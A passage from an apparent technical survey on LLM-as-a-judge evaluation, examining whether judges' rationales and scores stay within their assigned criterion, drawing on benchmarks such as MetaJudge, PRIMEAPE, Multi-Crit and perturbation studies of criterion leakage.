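None of these categories is meant for a real error reported under the wrong aspect. Suppose a judge assessing fluency marks a sentence because it gives the wrong final score. The error is real and the explanation is accurate, so an annotator could reasonably record both as correct. But Kartáč and colleagues define an error as an issue related to the assigned aspect, so a stricter annotator could mark the same span as "not an error". That category contains 47 spans (13% of the ensemble's reports), and the counts don't show how many are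 real errors reported under the wrong aspect and how many have nothing wrong with them.

One of the system's published examples shows that even a careful reader can find it hard to tell whether a reason stays on its criterion. The system gave a garbled one-sentence summary the lowest score for fluency, citing grammatical errors and "lack of coherence". The prompt had instructed it to ignore other aspects, and coherence is a separate aspect on its list. That aspect covers how a summary is organised from sentence to sentence, which can't be assessed in a single sentence. The phrase probably refers to the sentence making no sense, which is a fair complaint under a definition of fluency that includes being "easy to understand". Annotators could therefore disagree about whether the remark is out of scope, depending on whether they go by the word "coherence" or the problem it describes.

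A study of this kind could measure scope by asking annotators one more question. After grading the span and the explanation, but before learning which aspect the judge was assigned, they would say which aspect on the developer's list the explanation concerns. The wrong final score would then be recorded as a real error with a correct explanation but the wrong aspect.

### Matching reasons point by point

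Annotators who grade a judge's rationale read it first, so they may overlook what it left out. Annotators who write their own reasons first avoid this problem, but someone then has to compare two texts that may make the same point in different words. The usual solution is to split both texts into single points and match those.

An early version is MetaCritique, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, designed for scoring written feedback on a model's answer. GPT-4 splits the feedback into the smallest statements that make sense alone. Precision is the share of these statements that are factual. Recall is the share of statements in a reference critique that the feedback also contains or implies. The F1 score combines the two:

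F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Here GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so recall measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with a person. To test the method, two postgraduate students answered the same true-or-false questions as GPT-4, and a third reviewed their answers. GPT-4 matched the resulting labels 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as another student who labelled a sample of 100 (85% to 90%).

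MetaCritique's precision can't detect stray points because it tests only whether a statement is factual. All four points in the boiler rationale are true, so the rationale would get a precision of 1.0 even though two of the points have nothing to do with fluency.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* replaces the reference critique with reasons that people wrote. Its framework, MetaJudge, starts from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two responses and explained their choice. The researchers sampled 250 comparisons from each of four areas (general conversation, code, science and technology, and multilingual tasks). GPT-5 split each explanation into points, dropping repetition and generic remarks, and the researchers kept the comparisons that had three to seven points.

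The judge under test sees the same two responses, lists its own reasons in order of importance and then gives a verdict. Every judge has to list the same number of reasons, for example five, so that none can gain by writing more. A second model compares each human reason *i* with each of the judge's reasons *j* and gives the pair a score *s*ᵢⱼ from 0 to 1. A full match requires the same conditions and evidence, and a generic remark gets 0. The framework then looks for the best set of pairs, *π*, in which no reason from either list appears more than once:

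*S* = max over *π* of Σ *s*ᵢⱼ, summed over the pairs (*i*, *j*) in *π*

Rationale Consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovered. For *N* comparisons, where comparison *k* has *n*ₖ human reasons,

Rationale Consistency = (1/*N*) · Σₖ *S*ₖ / *n*ₖ

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from getting credit more than once for the same broad remark. Suppose an expert rejects a meeting summary because it omits the decision and gets the date wrong, and the judge writes only that the summary is unreliable. If the matching model gives this remark 0.3 against each of the expert's two reasons, the judge would get (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3 without the rule, but gets 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 with it.

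In one published case, a user asked for advertisements for Tips, with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit" of 100. The expert preferred response B, noting that response A left out the name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, but that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, because B labelled its advertisements as under 100 characters, used emoji and separated the options clearly. These reasons matched none of the expert's four points, so o3-mini scored 0%. The larger o3 also chose B, but its reasons included the excess length, the missing name and the trade-off over playing in advance, so it scored 75%.

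The contrast shows that a judge can reach a correct verdict for poor reasons. It doesn't show that o3-mini strayed from its criterion, since neither judge had a single criterion. If the assigned criterion had been layout, the remark about clearly separated options would have been in scope and would still have scored zero. If a judge were told to assess only whether the responses followed the user's instructions, the expert's objection to hashtags would be out of scope, but repeating it would still raise the judge's score by 25 percentage points.

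The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025. Models with similar verdict accuracy could differ widely in Rationale Consistency. For example, o3-mini's was almost 50% lower than o3's. Replacing the matching model hardly changed how the judges compared, with an *R*² of 0.983 between scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1, though both matching models could still make the same mistakes on individual matches. The ranking of judges was also fairly similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

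The researchers then trained their own judges. When they rewarded a model only for correct verdicts, its Rationale Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that cited specific evidence fell from 93.6% to 45.4%. Many of the other reasons were what the paper calls "criterion-grounded", meaning remarks such as "the code has a logical error" that sound professional but don't locate the fault. The term doesn't refer to keeping to an assigned criterion. When the reward was the verdict score multiplied by a score for matching human reasons, Rationale Consistency rose to 0.37. Verdicts also improved. The larger model averaged 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% under the verdict-only reward.

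Rationale Consistency measures recall, so a stray point lowers a judge's score only if it takes a place on the list that a matching reason could have filled. The training reward is a little stricter. For each matching reason, it calculates the fraction of listed reasons that match, up to and including that one, then adds these fractions and divides by the number of human reasons. If an expert gave two reasons and the judge lists both followed by a stray point, the reward is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. If the stray point comes first, the reward is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2, or about 0.58. A model trained this way has an incentive to put stray points last but not to leave them out.

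### Human reasons for each criterion

In HelpSteer3, people explain an overall preference, but studying whether reasons stay on their criterion requires human reasons written for each criterion separately. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides these. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses to 243 instructions in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose response A, response B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences explaining each choice. This produced 11,025 explained preferences. The guidelines required annotators to evaluate each criterion independently.

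In 225 pairs (10.2%), the annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another. Ties were common, at 72.4% for truthfulness and 94.6% for safety.

Twelve models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (all since surpassed by newer models), judged the same pairs. The team ran each judge with joint calls (all five criteria in one request) and separate calls (one request per criterion), with and without rationales. They measured agreement with the annotators mainly by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for A, B and tie, so a judge that always answers "tie" scores low. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in joint calls without rationales, scoring 49.4 out of 100. It was also the only judge more accurate (68.8%) than always giving the most common human answer for each criterion (66.0%).

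Without rationales, mean macro-F1 was nearly the same whether the judge was given the criteria together (38.3) or in separate calls (38.1). With rationales, separate calls did worse for every judge, by 3.0 points on average.

| With rationales | Joint calls | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 of verdicts | 39.6 | 36.6 |
| Mean length of rationale, in words | 32.9 | 65.3 |
| Support from the human reason (%) | 22.5 | 12.7 |
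| Coverage of the human reason (%) | 29.4 | 31.1 |
| Contradiction by the human reason (%) | 9.6 | 8.2 |

This result would surprise anyone who expects a judge to concentrate better on one criterion at a time. Part of the gap comes from weaker judges that often failed to give a usable verdict, because rationales helped these judges in joint calls. For the seven judges that reliably gave a usable verdict, the gap was still 2.3 points.

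The last three rows come from a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. For support, the model reads the human reason and estimates, for each sentence of the judge's rationale, the probability that the human reason entails it. Mikhailov and colleagues average these probabilities. Contradiction works the same way. Coverage reverses the direction and estimates how far the judge's rationale entails each sentence of the human reason. (This "support" is different from the sense used earlier, in which a rationale supports its verdict.)

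Support fell for all twelve judges when they made separate calls. If we treat support as roughly the share of a rationale's words that the human reason backs, a joint-call rationale has about 7 backed words and a separate-call rationale has about 8. The human reason does not back the other 31 or so words that the separate-call rationale adds.

Those words could be remarks about other criteria. In a joint call, a judge that notices a factual error can mention it under truthfulness, but in a separate call about naturalness it can only mention the error there. Other explanations don't require the judge to have strayed from the criterion. Support requires the human reason to entail the judge's sentence, so a judge that makes the same point in more detail can lose support. GPT-5's coverage rose from 26.1% to 35.6% in separate calls, which suggests that at least some of its longer text captured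 more of what people had said. The team also extracted the rationales differently. They took only the labelled explanation for each criterion from joint calls, but took everything except the verdict, including any preamble, from separate calls.

Support, coverage and contradiction were not checked against human judgements. Only one annotator labelled each pair, so the data can't be used to measure how far one person's reasons would support another's. A support score of 12.7% looks very low, but it is hard to know how low without that comparison between people.

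A different test showed that a rationale can be persuasive even when its verdict is wrong, meaning that it disagrees with the annotator's. People read 390 judge rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and said which verdict each one expressed. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they recovered it from 87% of the rationales and the correct verdict from only 2%. When the judge's verdict was correct, they recovered it from 85%, so rationales for wrong verdicts were just as clear. Two annotators per language agreed on 92% of the rationales they both read. The inference model recovered the wrong verdict from only 70% of the rationales for wrong verdicts.

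In the terms used earlier, this tests support, not scope. The content of the rationales is a better guide to whether the verdict is right. Rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of the human reasons, while those for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39%.

The remaining results concern only verdicts, but two of them are relevant to whether judges stay on the criterion. The five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and the difference was largest for naturalness, where Cohen's kappa was 0.47 among judges and 0.24 between judges and people. These judges seem to share an idea of naturalness that the annotators don't hold, which is a reason to be cautious about using one to check another. Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer responses more often than people did, and the difference was again largest for naturalness, at 6.5 percentage points. Length may be influencing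 verdicts on naturalness, which is about flow and tone, though longer responses also differ in content. Judges chose the first response in both presentation orders in 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in 4.2%. In nine of twelve pairings, they favoured responses from their own model family, by 5 to 11 points.

### What an unmatched point means

A point in a judge's rationale that matches no human reason may be out of scope, false, trivial, or a good observation that the person didn't write down. The last possibility is common because people write less than models do. In Sun and colleagues' data, human critiques averaged 3.31 separate statements and model critiques 8.10. Even if a model critique of average length contained every point in an average human one, one-to-one matching would leave 59% of its statements unmatched. Mikhailov and colleagues likewise warn that their human reasons may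 omit valid justifications.

PRIMEAPE therefore doesn't measure scope as published, because it compares each rationale only with the human reason for the same criterion. But its data would allow a better test, comparing each rationale with the human reasons for the other criteria too. One of its pairs answers a question about the actor Chris Tucker's first film. Response A correctly names *House Party 3* and response B names the wrong film. The annotator called naturalness a tie, because both responses were clear and concise, and preferred A on truthfulness, because B was inaccurate. Suppose a judge prefers A on naturalness and writes that B names the wrong film. The published comparison would show only that the annotator's reason for naturalness doesn't support this point. The wider comparison would also show that the annotator put the point under truthfulness.

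An auditor could run this comparison for every sentence of every rationale. A sentence that matches only the human reason for another criterion is likely a stray point, and the match shows which criterion it belongs to. If a sentence matches no human reason, the test can't classify it. The auditor would have to leave out overall quality, because reasons for that criterion can legitimately cover everything. In the film example, the annotator's reason for overall quality repeats the point about accuracy. The test would miss many stray points, because people wrote only two or three sentences per criterion.

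The simplest way to resolve the undetermined points is to combine the two designs and have people check whether a sample of these points falls within the criterion. If 60% of a judge's points are unmatched, and people find that 30% of a random sample of these fall outside the criterion, then about 18% of all the judge's points are unmatched and out of scope. Researchers could also use the labels to test the point-by-point scope checker proposed in the previous section.

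### When the human reasons drift

The 18% is a lower estimate, because a matched point can also be out of scope. People may bring other criteria into their reasons, and a judge then scores higher for making the same mistake. Suppose a person rating the fluency of the boiler summary objects to the clumsy phrase and to the missing decision. A judge that mentions only the clumsy phrase keeps to the criterion but recovers half of the human reasons, while one that mentions both recovers all of them.

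PRIMEAPE's instruction to treat each criterion independently should reduce this drift, but the same annotator wrote all five reasons for a pair in one sitting, so a conspicuous fault could easily appear in several of them. The annotators may also have understood the criteria differently. On naturalness, they recorded ties in 95.1% of the French pairs and 2.5% of the Hindi pairs. Differences between the French and Hindi responses may explain some of this gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

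It therefore makes sense to check the human reasons for scope before using them as a reference, with the same definitions and procedure as for the judge's. In the boiler example, this would remove the missing decision from the human list. The first judge would then recover all the remaining reasons, and the second judge's extra point would be left unmatched. The check would also show how often people stray from the criterion under the same instructions, which gives a baseline for the judge's rate.

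## Experiments that change the text or the criterion

Comparing a judge's reasons with human ones can show that a remark belongs to another criterion, but not whether the fault it mentions changed the score. An experiment can test that by changing only one thing. Some researchers damage one aspect of a text and have the judge score it again on every aspect, while others keep the text and change the criterion. Almost all the evidence below is about scores, not written reasons.

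### Damaging one aspect of a text

Suppose a summary of a board meeting gives the correct date, 14 May. A researcher changes the date to 4 May and has a judge rate both versions. The score for consistency with the minutes should fall, and so should the score for overall quality, which includes consistency. The fluency score should stay the same, because the sentences are as well written as before. If it also falls, and the same happens across many summaries, factual errors are affecting the fluency scores.

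The edit is a perturbation that allows two tests. The directional expectation test checks whether the scores that should fall do so, and the invariance test checks whether the other scores stay the same.

Hu, Gao and colleagues ran the largest study of this kind in 2024, on models that are now old. They first had GPT-3.5 rate SummEval summaries, and noticed that its scores for one aspect sometimes agreed better with human scores for a different aspect. The stray remarks in its fluency analyses, mentioned earlier, are direct evidence of rationales leaving their criterion, but they are selected cases and don't show how often this happens. The experiments that followed measured scores rather than rationales.

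Their tree of eleven aspects determines which scores each edit should affect. Overall quality is at the top and covers readability and adequacy. Readability covers fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency covers grammaticality. Adequacy (how well the text matches the content the task requires) covers informativeness and faithfulness. Faithfulness covers non-contradiction (nothing conflicts with the source) and non-hallucination (nothing goes beyond it). An edit should lower the scores for the aspect it targets and every aspect above it, and no others. For example, a spelling mistake should lower the scores for grammaticality, fluency, readability and overall quality.

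The team designed 18 types of edit. In one example, the original summary says that Josh wants a tablet and his friend Brian recommends brands other than Apple. The spelling edit produces "Josh wantts to buy a tablet", the conflicting-fact edit has Brian call Apple the best brand, and the sentence-deletion edit drops the last sentence. The team made four types of edit with simple rules and the other 14 with GPT-4, which they gave ten handwritten examples of each.

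They applied all 18 edits to 1,000 texts: summaries of news and dialogues, paraphrases, and descriptions of tables. GPT-4 had written or improved 800 of these texts so that they would start with few faults. Before the edits, the texts scored about 5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a score could fall by at most 4 points. The judge wrote an analysis before each rating, and the team sampled ten ratings for each text on each criterion.

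For criterion *i* and edit *j*, the average fall over *N* texts is

*d*ᵢⱼ = (1/*N*) · Σₖ [*M*(*x*ₖ, *v*ₖ, *c*ᵢ) − *M*(*p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ), *v*ₖ, *c*ᵢ)]

Here *M* is the judge's score, *x*ₖ the original text, *p*ⱼ(*x*ₖ) the edited text, *c*ᵢ the criterion, and *v*ₖ the other material in the prompt, such as the source. The falls then go into two sets:

S_T = {*d*ᵢⱼ : edit *j* should affect criterion *i*}

S_F = {*d*ᵢⱼ : edit *j* should not affect criterion *i*}

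Values in S_T should be clearly above zero, and values in S_F should be zero.

The 40 annotators mentioned earlier checked the sorting by comparing original and edited texts under one criterion at a time and saying which was better, if either. They made 23,040 judgements, but on only four of the 1,000 texts. With detailed definitions, their most common answer agreed with the tree for 187 of the 198 combinations of 11 aspects and 18 edits (94.4%). They disagreed with the tree about contradictions, for example, which they thought also counted as hallucinations. The team left such disputed combinations out of both sets.

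The table gives some of GPT-3.5's average falls with detailed definitions. An asterisk marks falls that the tree predicts.

| Edit | Target aspect | Fall on target | Fall on fluency | Fall on coherence | Fall on non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65* | 3.27* | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Inverted word order | Fluency | 1.30* | 1.30* | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Sentences swapped | Coherence | 0.15* | 0.17 | 0.15* | 0.14 |
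| Sentence deleted | Informativeness | 0.11* | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Invented details added | Non-hallucination | 2.17* | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Conflicting facts | Non-contradiction | 3.68* | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68* |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score by 1.16 points, about a third as much as they lowered the fluency score. This is leakage, but GPT-3.5 still distinguished the two aspects to some extent. It hardly distinguished fluency from non-contradiction when the text contained conflicting facts. These lowered fluency by 2.80 points, 76% as much as they lowered non-contradiction, although a reader who hadn't seen the source would have found nothing wrong with Brian recommending Apple.

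Swapping or deleting sentences affected the other criteria much less, but this is weak evidence that the judge stayed on its criterion. Deleting a sentence lowered informativeness, its target, by only 0.11 and fluency by only 0.05. The judge barely responded to the missing content, so there was little effect that could spread to other scores. In the boiler case, these results suggest that GPT-3.5 would lower the fluency score for the wrong date but not for the missing decision.

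GPT-4, which the team tested on a fifth of the data, reacted to more of the faults. Its overall-quality score fell by 0.77 when a sentence was missing (0.10 for GPT-3.5) and by 1.93 when a statement was negated (0.31 for GPT-3.5). But it did worse on the invariance test, especially with grammatical errors and contradictions. When a judge detects more faults, more of them can affect its scores on unrelated criteria, so a stronger model isn't necessarily better at keeping criteria apart. Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically as a judge, did worst on both tests.

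### Attempts to stop the leakage

More detailed definitions helped people but did not reliably reduce GPT-3.5's unwanted falls in score, though they should have if vague definitions were the cause. The annotators' answers matched the tree for 76.8% of combinations when the definition merely restated the term ("whether the target is fluent") and for 94.4% when it was detailed. GPT-3.5's scores changed in nearly the same way whichever of five styles of definition it received, although more detail made it react more strongly to relevant faults and made its scores for different aspects somewhat less alike. When Hu, Gao and colleagues left the criterion empty or replaced it with the word "Aspect", the judge was still sensitive to grammar and contradictions. They concluded that this sensitivity is probably part of how the models evaluate by default, and that it persists whatever the criterion.

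They then tried four remedies:

- They told the judge to rely solely on the given criterion.
- They had it list the problems relevant to the criterion first, then base its score on their severity.
- They had it write a preliminary evaluation, check whether this strictly followed the criterion, and produce an improved version.
- They added the definitions of the other aspects to the prompt, so that the judge would know what to leave out.

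The explicit instruction brought "only slight and unstable improvements". The others helped to varying degrees, but none had a generally significant effect.

Of these experiments, the self-check is the most similar to the scope checks described earlier, and its failure is a reason for caution about using a scope check to repair scores. The judge had already read the text, so it could delete a stray remark without changing the score. The experiment measured only whether the scores improved, so the revised analyses may have kept to their criterion better.

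### Later tests with edited texts

Hu, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on Themis. They edited texts from the same four kinds of task to damage fluency, coherence, informativeness or consistency, and measured how much the ratings changed on aspects the edits should not have affected, where a smaller change is better.

| Kind of text | Themis | GPT-4 | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
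| Dialogue summaries | 0.841 | 1.158 | 1.095 |
| News summaries | 0.748 | 0.896 | 1.433 |
| Paraphrases | 0.698 | 0.929 | 1.051 |
| Table descriptions | 0.860 | 0.923 | 1.485 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.976 | 1.266 |

Themis did best on every task. Its average change was 0.787, about a fifth smaller than GPT-4's but still large for aspects that should not have changed at all.

These averages also leave out how much each judge's ratings moved on the aspects that should have changed, so a judge that ignored every edit would have scored a perfect zero. Insensitivity to the edits is unlikely to explain Themis's lead, because its ratings also agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4's did (an average correlation of 0.542 compared with 0.521), but the table alone can't rule that out.

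Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, state this problem formally. They define two probabilities for a judge and a given set of edits:

*S* = P(the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not change it)

*R* = P(the verdict changes after an edit that should change it)

A judge that returns the same verdict for everything has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both judges are useless but average 0.5, so the researchers always report *S* and *R* together. Both figures also depend on how strict the judge is, so the researchers ask each judge for a graded score and apply their own cutoff, which lets them compare *R* at similar levels of *S*.

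One study tested seven LLM judges on whether they could tell when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. People, not models, decided which edits changed the right answer. Where *S* was at least 0.90, the judges had an *S* of 0.945 but an *R* of only 0.319, so they missed about two-thirds of the edits that mattered. They were 12 percentage points better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases than at noticing that it had become more confident.

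Whether an edit should change a verdict depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues point out that making a text's register more uniform should affect a verdict on its tone but not one on whether its claims are justified. Their harmless edits changed features such as register, clause order, length and formatting. None damaged another aspect of quality, so an *S* of 0.945 doesn't show that these judges would ignore a wrong date when scoring fluency.

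None of the newer studies cited here tests a model from 2025 or 2026 with Hu, Gao and colleagues' 18 edits. The original figures, for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, show that leakage can be severe, but they can't be used to estimate how severe it is in a current judge.

### Improving one aspect instead

An edit can also make a text better. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such edits to look for what they call criteria entanglement bias, a judge's tendency to give similar scores on all its criteria. For role-play dialogues, they instructed a model to improve the storyline, for example by removing repetition and contradictions, while leaving three other dimensions unchanged, including how well the characters matched their descriptions. They then counted how often the score rose by at least 10 points for role-play and 0.5 for creative writing.

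In creative writing, DeepSeek-R1's score rose that much for 34% of the edited texts, compared with 8% without the edits. For GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 19% and 4%. All five judges in this test showed an increase. Results for role-play were weaker and less consistent. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 13% to 21%, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 15% to 9%. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the role-play scheme, in which judges assess each dimension independently and deduct points for specific faults.

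These figures are weak evidence of entanglement, because a dialogue with a better storyline deserves a higher score and the success rate counts any sufficient rise. To show that the better storyline also raised scores on the three dimensions the edit was supposed to leave alone, one would have to examine those scores separately.

Another of their results is more relevant to rationales because it concerns the faults a judge reports. They had judges list the faults in role-play dialogues that contained up to 20 known faults. When judges assessed all the dimensions together, they reported at most about 15 faults, however many there were. Assessing one dimension at a time removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two faults even when there were none.

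That may lead to out-of-scope points. A judge asked only about the fluency of a well-written summary may still look for something to criticise, such as a wrong date. The counts can't show whether this happened, since the judge could just as easily invent a fluency fault. Anyone comparing scores before and after an edit should also keep the other criteria in the request the same, because *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how the verdict on one criterion can shift with the others assessed alongside it.

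### Keeping the text and changing the criterion

If a judge follows its criterion, changing the criterion should change some of its verdicts on the same text. This design avoids the difficulty of editing a text so that only one quality changes.

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, varied how much they told the judges. A generic prompt asked only for the quality of a response. A second prompt named a criterion, and a third added its definition and a description of each score. Without a prompt, the researchers also measured perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. They compared the results with human ratings on 34 criteria from eight datasets.

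| Correlation with human ratings | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, all criteria | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B, all criteria | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium, all criteria | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| All judges, fluency only | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but describing it added almost nothing. Phi-3 did worse with the full description than with the name alone. The fluency results are the most relevant. Judges agreed with human fluency ratings about equally well whether they were asked about fluency or just about quality, and perplexity agreed with those ratings better than any of the prompts did.

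The judges may have given much the same general rating each time, but they could also have rated the texts differently under each prompt and come equally close to the human ratings. Descriptions helped more with less familiar criteria. On a dataset of stories with criteria such as how far the plot obeys common sense, the correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the name and 0.340 with the description. So the judges did use the descriptions, at least for the less familiar criteria. The prompts asked for a score without a rationale, and all the models are old.

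A harsher test is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict flips. In the *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* experiment mentioned earlier, most verdicts didn't. That result may make the judge look worse than it was. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria for 1,000 health conversations, and the researchers checked the pairs only qualitatively. Some reversals also shouldn't change the verdict. If one criterion rewards advice to see a doctor and its reverse rewards advice not to, a response that gives neither kind of advice fails both.

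### Pairs with a different winner on each criterion

*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids artificial criteria by finding pairs of responses in which people prefer one response on one criterion and the other on another. The benchmark has 425 prompts, each with an image and a question. Nine doctoral students compared the responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness, factuality or clarity. Three of them annotated each pair, and the team kept a preference only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. For 315 of the prompts, the preferred response differs between at least two criteria.

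The judge also receives one criterion at a time, and three measures summarise its verdicts:

- Pluralistic accuracy (PAcc) is the share of prompts on which the judge is right about every criterion.
- Trade-off sensitivity (TOS) covers only prompts with a conflict. It is the share on which the judge gives different verdicts for at least one pair of conflicting criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round.
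- The conflict matching rate (CMR) is the share of all conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both verdicts right.

Suppose people prefer response A on completeness and visual detail, but response B on factuality. Factuality then conflicts with each of the other two criteria. A judge that chooses A on all three is right about two of them, but it has detected no trade-off and resolved neither conflict. A judge that chooses A on completeness and B on the other two is also right about two, but it has detected the trade-off and resolved one of the two conflicts, the one between completeness and factuality. Ordinary accuracy is the same for both judges, although only the second changed its verdict with the criterion.

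The table gives results for a selection of the 25 judges on open-ended questions, in per cent.

| Judge | Accuracy per criterion | PAcc | TOS | CMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 38.5 |
| R1-Reward | 55.8 | 17.7 | 45.6 | 20.4 |
| UnifiedReward | 55.2 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |

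The best PAcc, o4-mini's 32.8%, is low partly because PAcc requires a judge to be right on every criterion for a prompt. Prompts have 3.3 criteria on average, so a judge that is right 69.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right on about 30% of prompts. o4-mini's PAcc therefore mostly reflects ordinary mistakes and doesn't show that the model confuses criteria.

CMR is more informative. Two independent verdicts that are each right 69.7% of the time would both be right 49% of the time, but o4-mini got both right only 43.1% of the time. For GPT-5, the same calculation gives 47%, and the actual figure was 38.5%. These shortfalls suggest some tendency to favour the same response whatever the criterion, though conflicting criteria may also be harder to judge. The benchmark's reasoning problems show no sign of this tendency for o4-mini, whose CMR of 65.8% was almost exactly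 what its accuracy of 80.9% would predict.

UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained further as a judge, is a much clearer case. Its accuracy per criterion is slightly higher than the original model's, but it distinguished between conflicting criteria on only 16.5% of the prompts where it should have, compared with 36.1% for the original. A judge that tossed a coin for each criterion would score at least 50% on this measure and have a CMR of about 25%. UnifiedReward apparently picks the response it prefers overall, whatever the criterion. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to training on overall preferences, which does little to teach a model to attend to individual criteria. R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, improved on these measures for open-ended questions, so such training doesn't always have the same effect.

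The benchmark is harder than ordinary use because the team discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality, and mostly kept prompts with conflicts. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The annotators justified each preference in writing, but all three measures use only verdicts, so a judge could get a perfect CMR even if its rationales were full of remarks about other criteria.

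### When an unwanted change is not leakage

Multi-Crit relies on human preferences for each criterion. Testing with edited texts requires an assumption about which scores should change, and that assumption can be wrong because of the edit or the tree.

Hu, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their edits have some effect on other aspects, which could explain some of the decreases they found. For example, in the 2024 study, GPT-4 damaged non-hallucination by inserting phrases such as "who has extensive experience in tech gadget reviews" into the summary about Josh. Simplicity scores fell by 1.10 points on average after such edits. They were not supposed to change, but the sentences had become longer and more complicated, so the judge may have been right. In the conflicting-fact example, however, the sentences are about as long and as natural as the originals, so a fall of 2.80 in fluency is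 hard to explain by anything but the facts.

An evaluator can check for such side effects by having people rate the edited texts on the aspects that should have stayed the same. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing judges, makes part of this routine by stating where each type of edit applies, how the verdict should change and what validation the edit needs. Harmless edits, such as replacing a word with an equally natural synonym, are also useful for comparison. If the fluency score falls by 0.2 after those as well, a fall of 0.2 after a factual edit isn't evidence that the judge is responding to the facts.

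Whether a change in score counts as correct can depend on the choice of tree. The fall of 3.27 in fluency after spelling mistakes counts as correct because the tree puts grammaticality under fluency. The QCET taxonomy puts them on separate branches, so the same fall might count as leakage there. Inverting the word order was meant to damage fluency but not grammaticality, yet grammaticality fell by 1.48 and fluency by only 1.30. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether "Better than Apple are other brands" breaks a rule of grammar or is merely awkward. As with rationales, the fairest standard is the definition in the judge's prompt, and an evaluator whose definitions differ from Hu, Gao and colleagues' needs to work out the expected changes again.

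The effect of an edit also varies from text to text. Deleting the last sentence of a summary might remove its main point or a trivial detail. When the team took a majority for each of the four texts and then a majority of those results, agreement with the tree dropped from 94.4% to 87.9%. Four texts are too few to tell how often the expected changes would be wrong across the other 996.

### Reading the rationales as well

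Even a perfectly clean edit shows only that a fault changed the score. GPT-3.5 could have lowered its fluency score because of a conflicting fact and then written that the phrasing was awkward, and a scope check would pass that rationale. Chehbouni and colleagues note that the studies documenting confusion between criteria did not examine whether the judges' explanations were faithful. In the experiment by Hu, Gao and colleagues, the judges wrote an analysis before every rating, so it could have measured both leakage and scope.

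An evaluator can keep the rationales for the original and edited texts and check whether the planted fault appears in them. This is easier than a general scope check because the checker knows what to look for. If the edit only changes 14 May to 4 May, any complaint about the date in a fluency rationale is out of scope, and the edit must have prompted it.

Suppose the evaluator does this with 100 summaries. The fluency score falls in 30 cases, by more than it varies when the judge rates the same text twice. The rationale mentions the date in 20 cases, and 12 of these are among the 30. In those 12, the judge reports a fault that probably lowered the score. In the other 8, the rationale goes outside the criterion but the score does not fall. In the remaining 18 of the 30, the change affects the score but the rationale doesn't mention the date. A scope check alone would flag 20 rationales and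 miss those 18 cases, while a test on scores would find all 30 falls but miss the 8 off-criterion remarks.

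## What the pattern of scores across criteria shows

An auditor can look for criterion leakage in a table of scores, without edited texts or rationales. If factual errors lower a judge's fluency scores, its scores for fluency and consistency will rise and fall together more than they should. To check for this, the auditor compares the judge's correlations between criteria with those of people who rated the same texts. This comparison provides evidence about the judge's scores but not about its written rationales.

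Comparing scores across criteria tests discriminant validity, which requires that a rater's scores for two qualities correlate no more strongly than the qualities themselves do. Any excess correlation is called halo. The usual explanation is that a general impression of the text influences every score, but one conspicuous fault can produce the same pattern if it also affects scores for unrelated criteria.

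### Why a high correlation may be real

Suppose two systems each summarise four meetings, and the correct marks for fluency and consistency, in that order, are:

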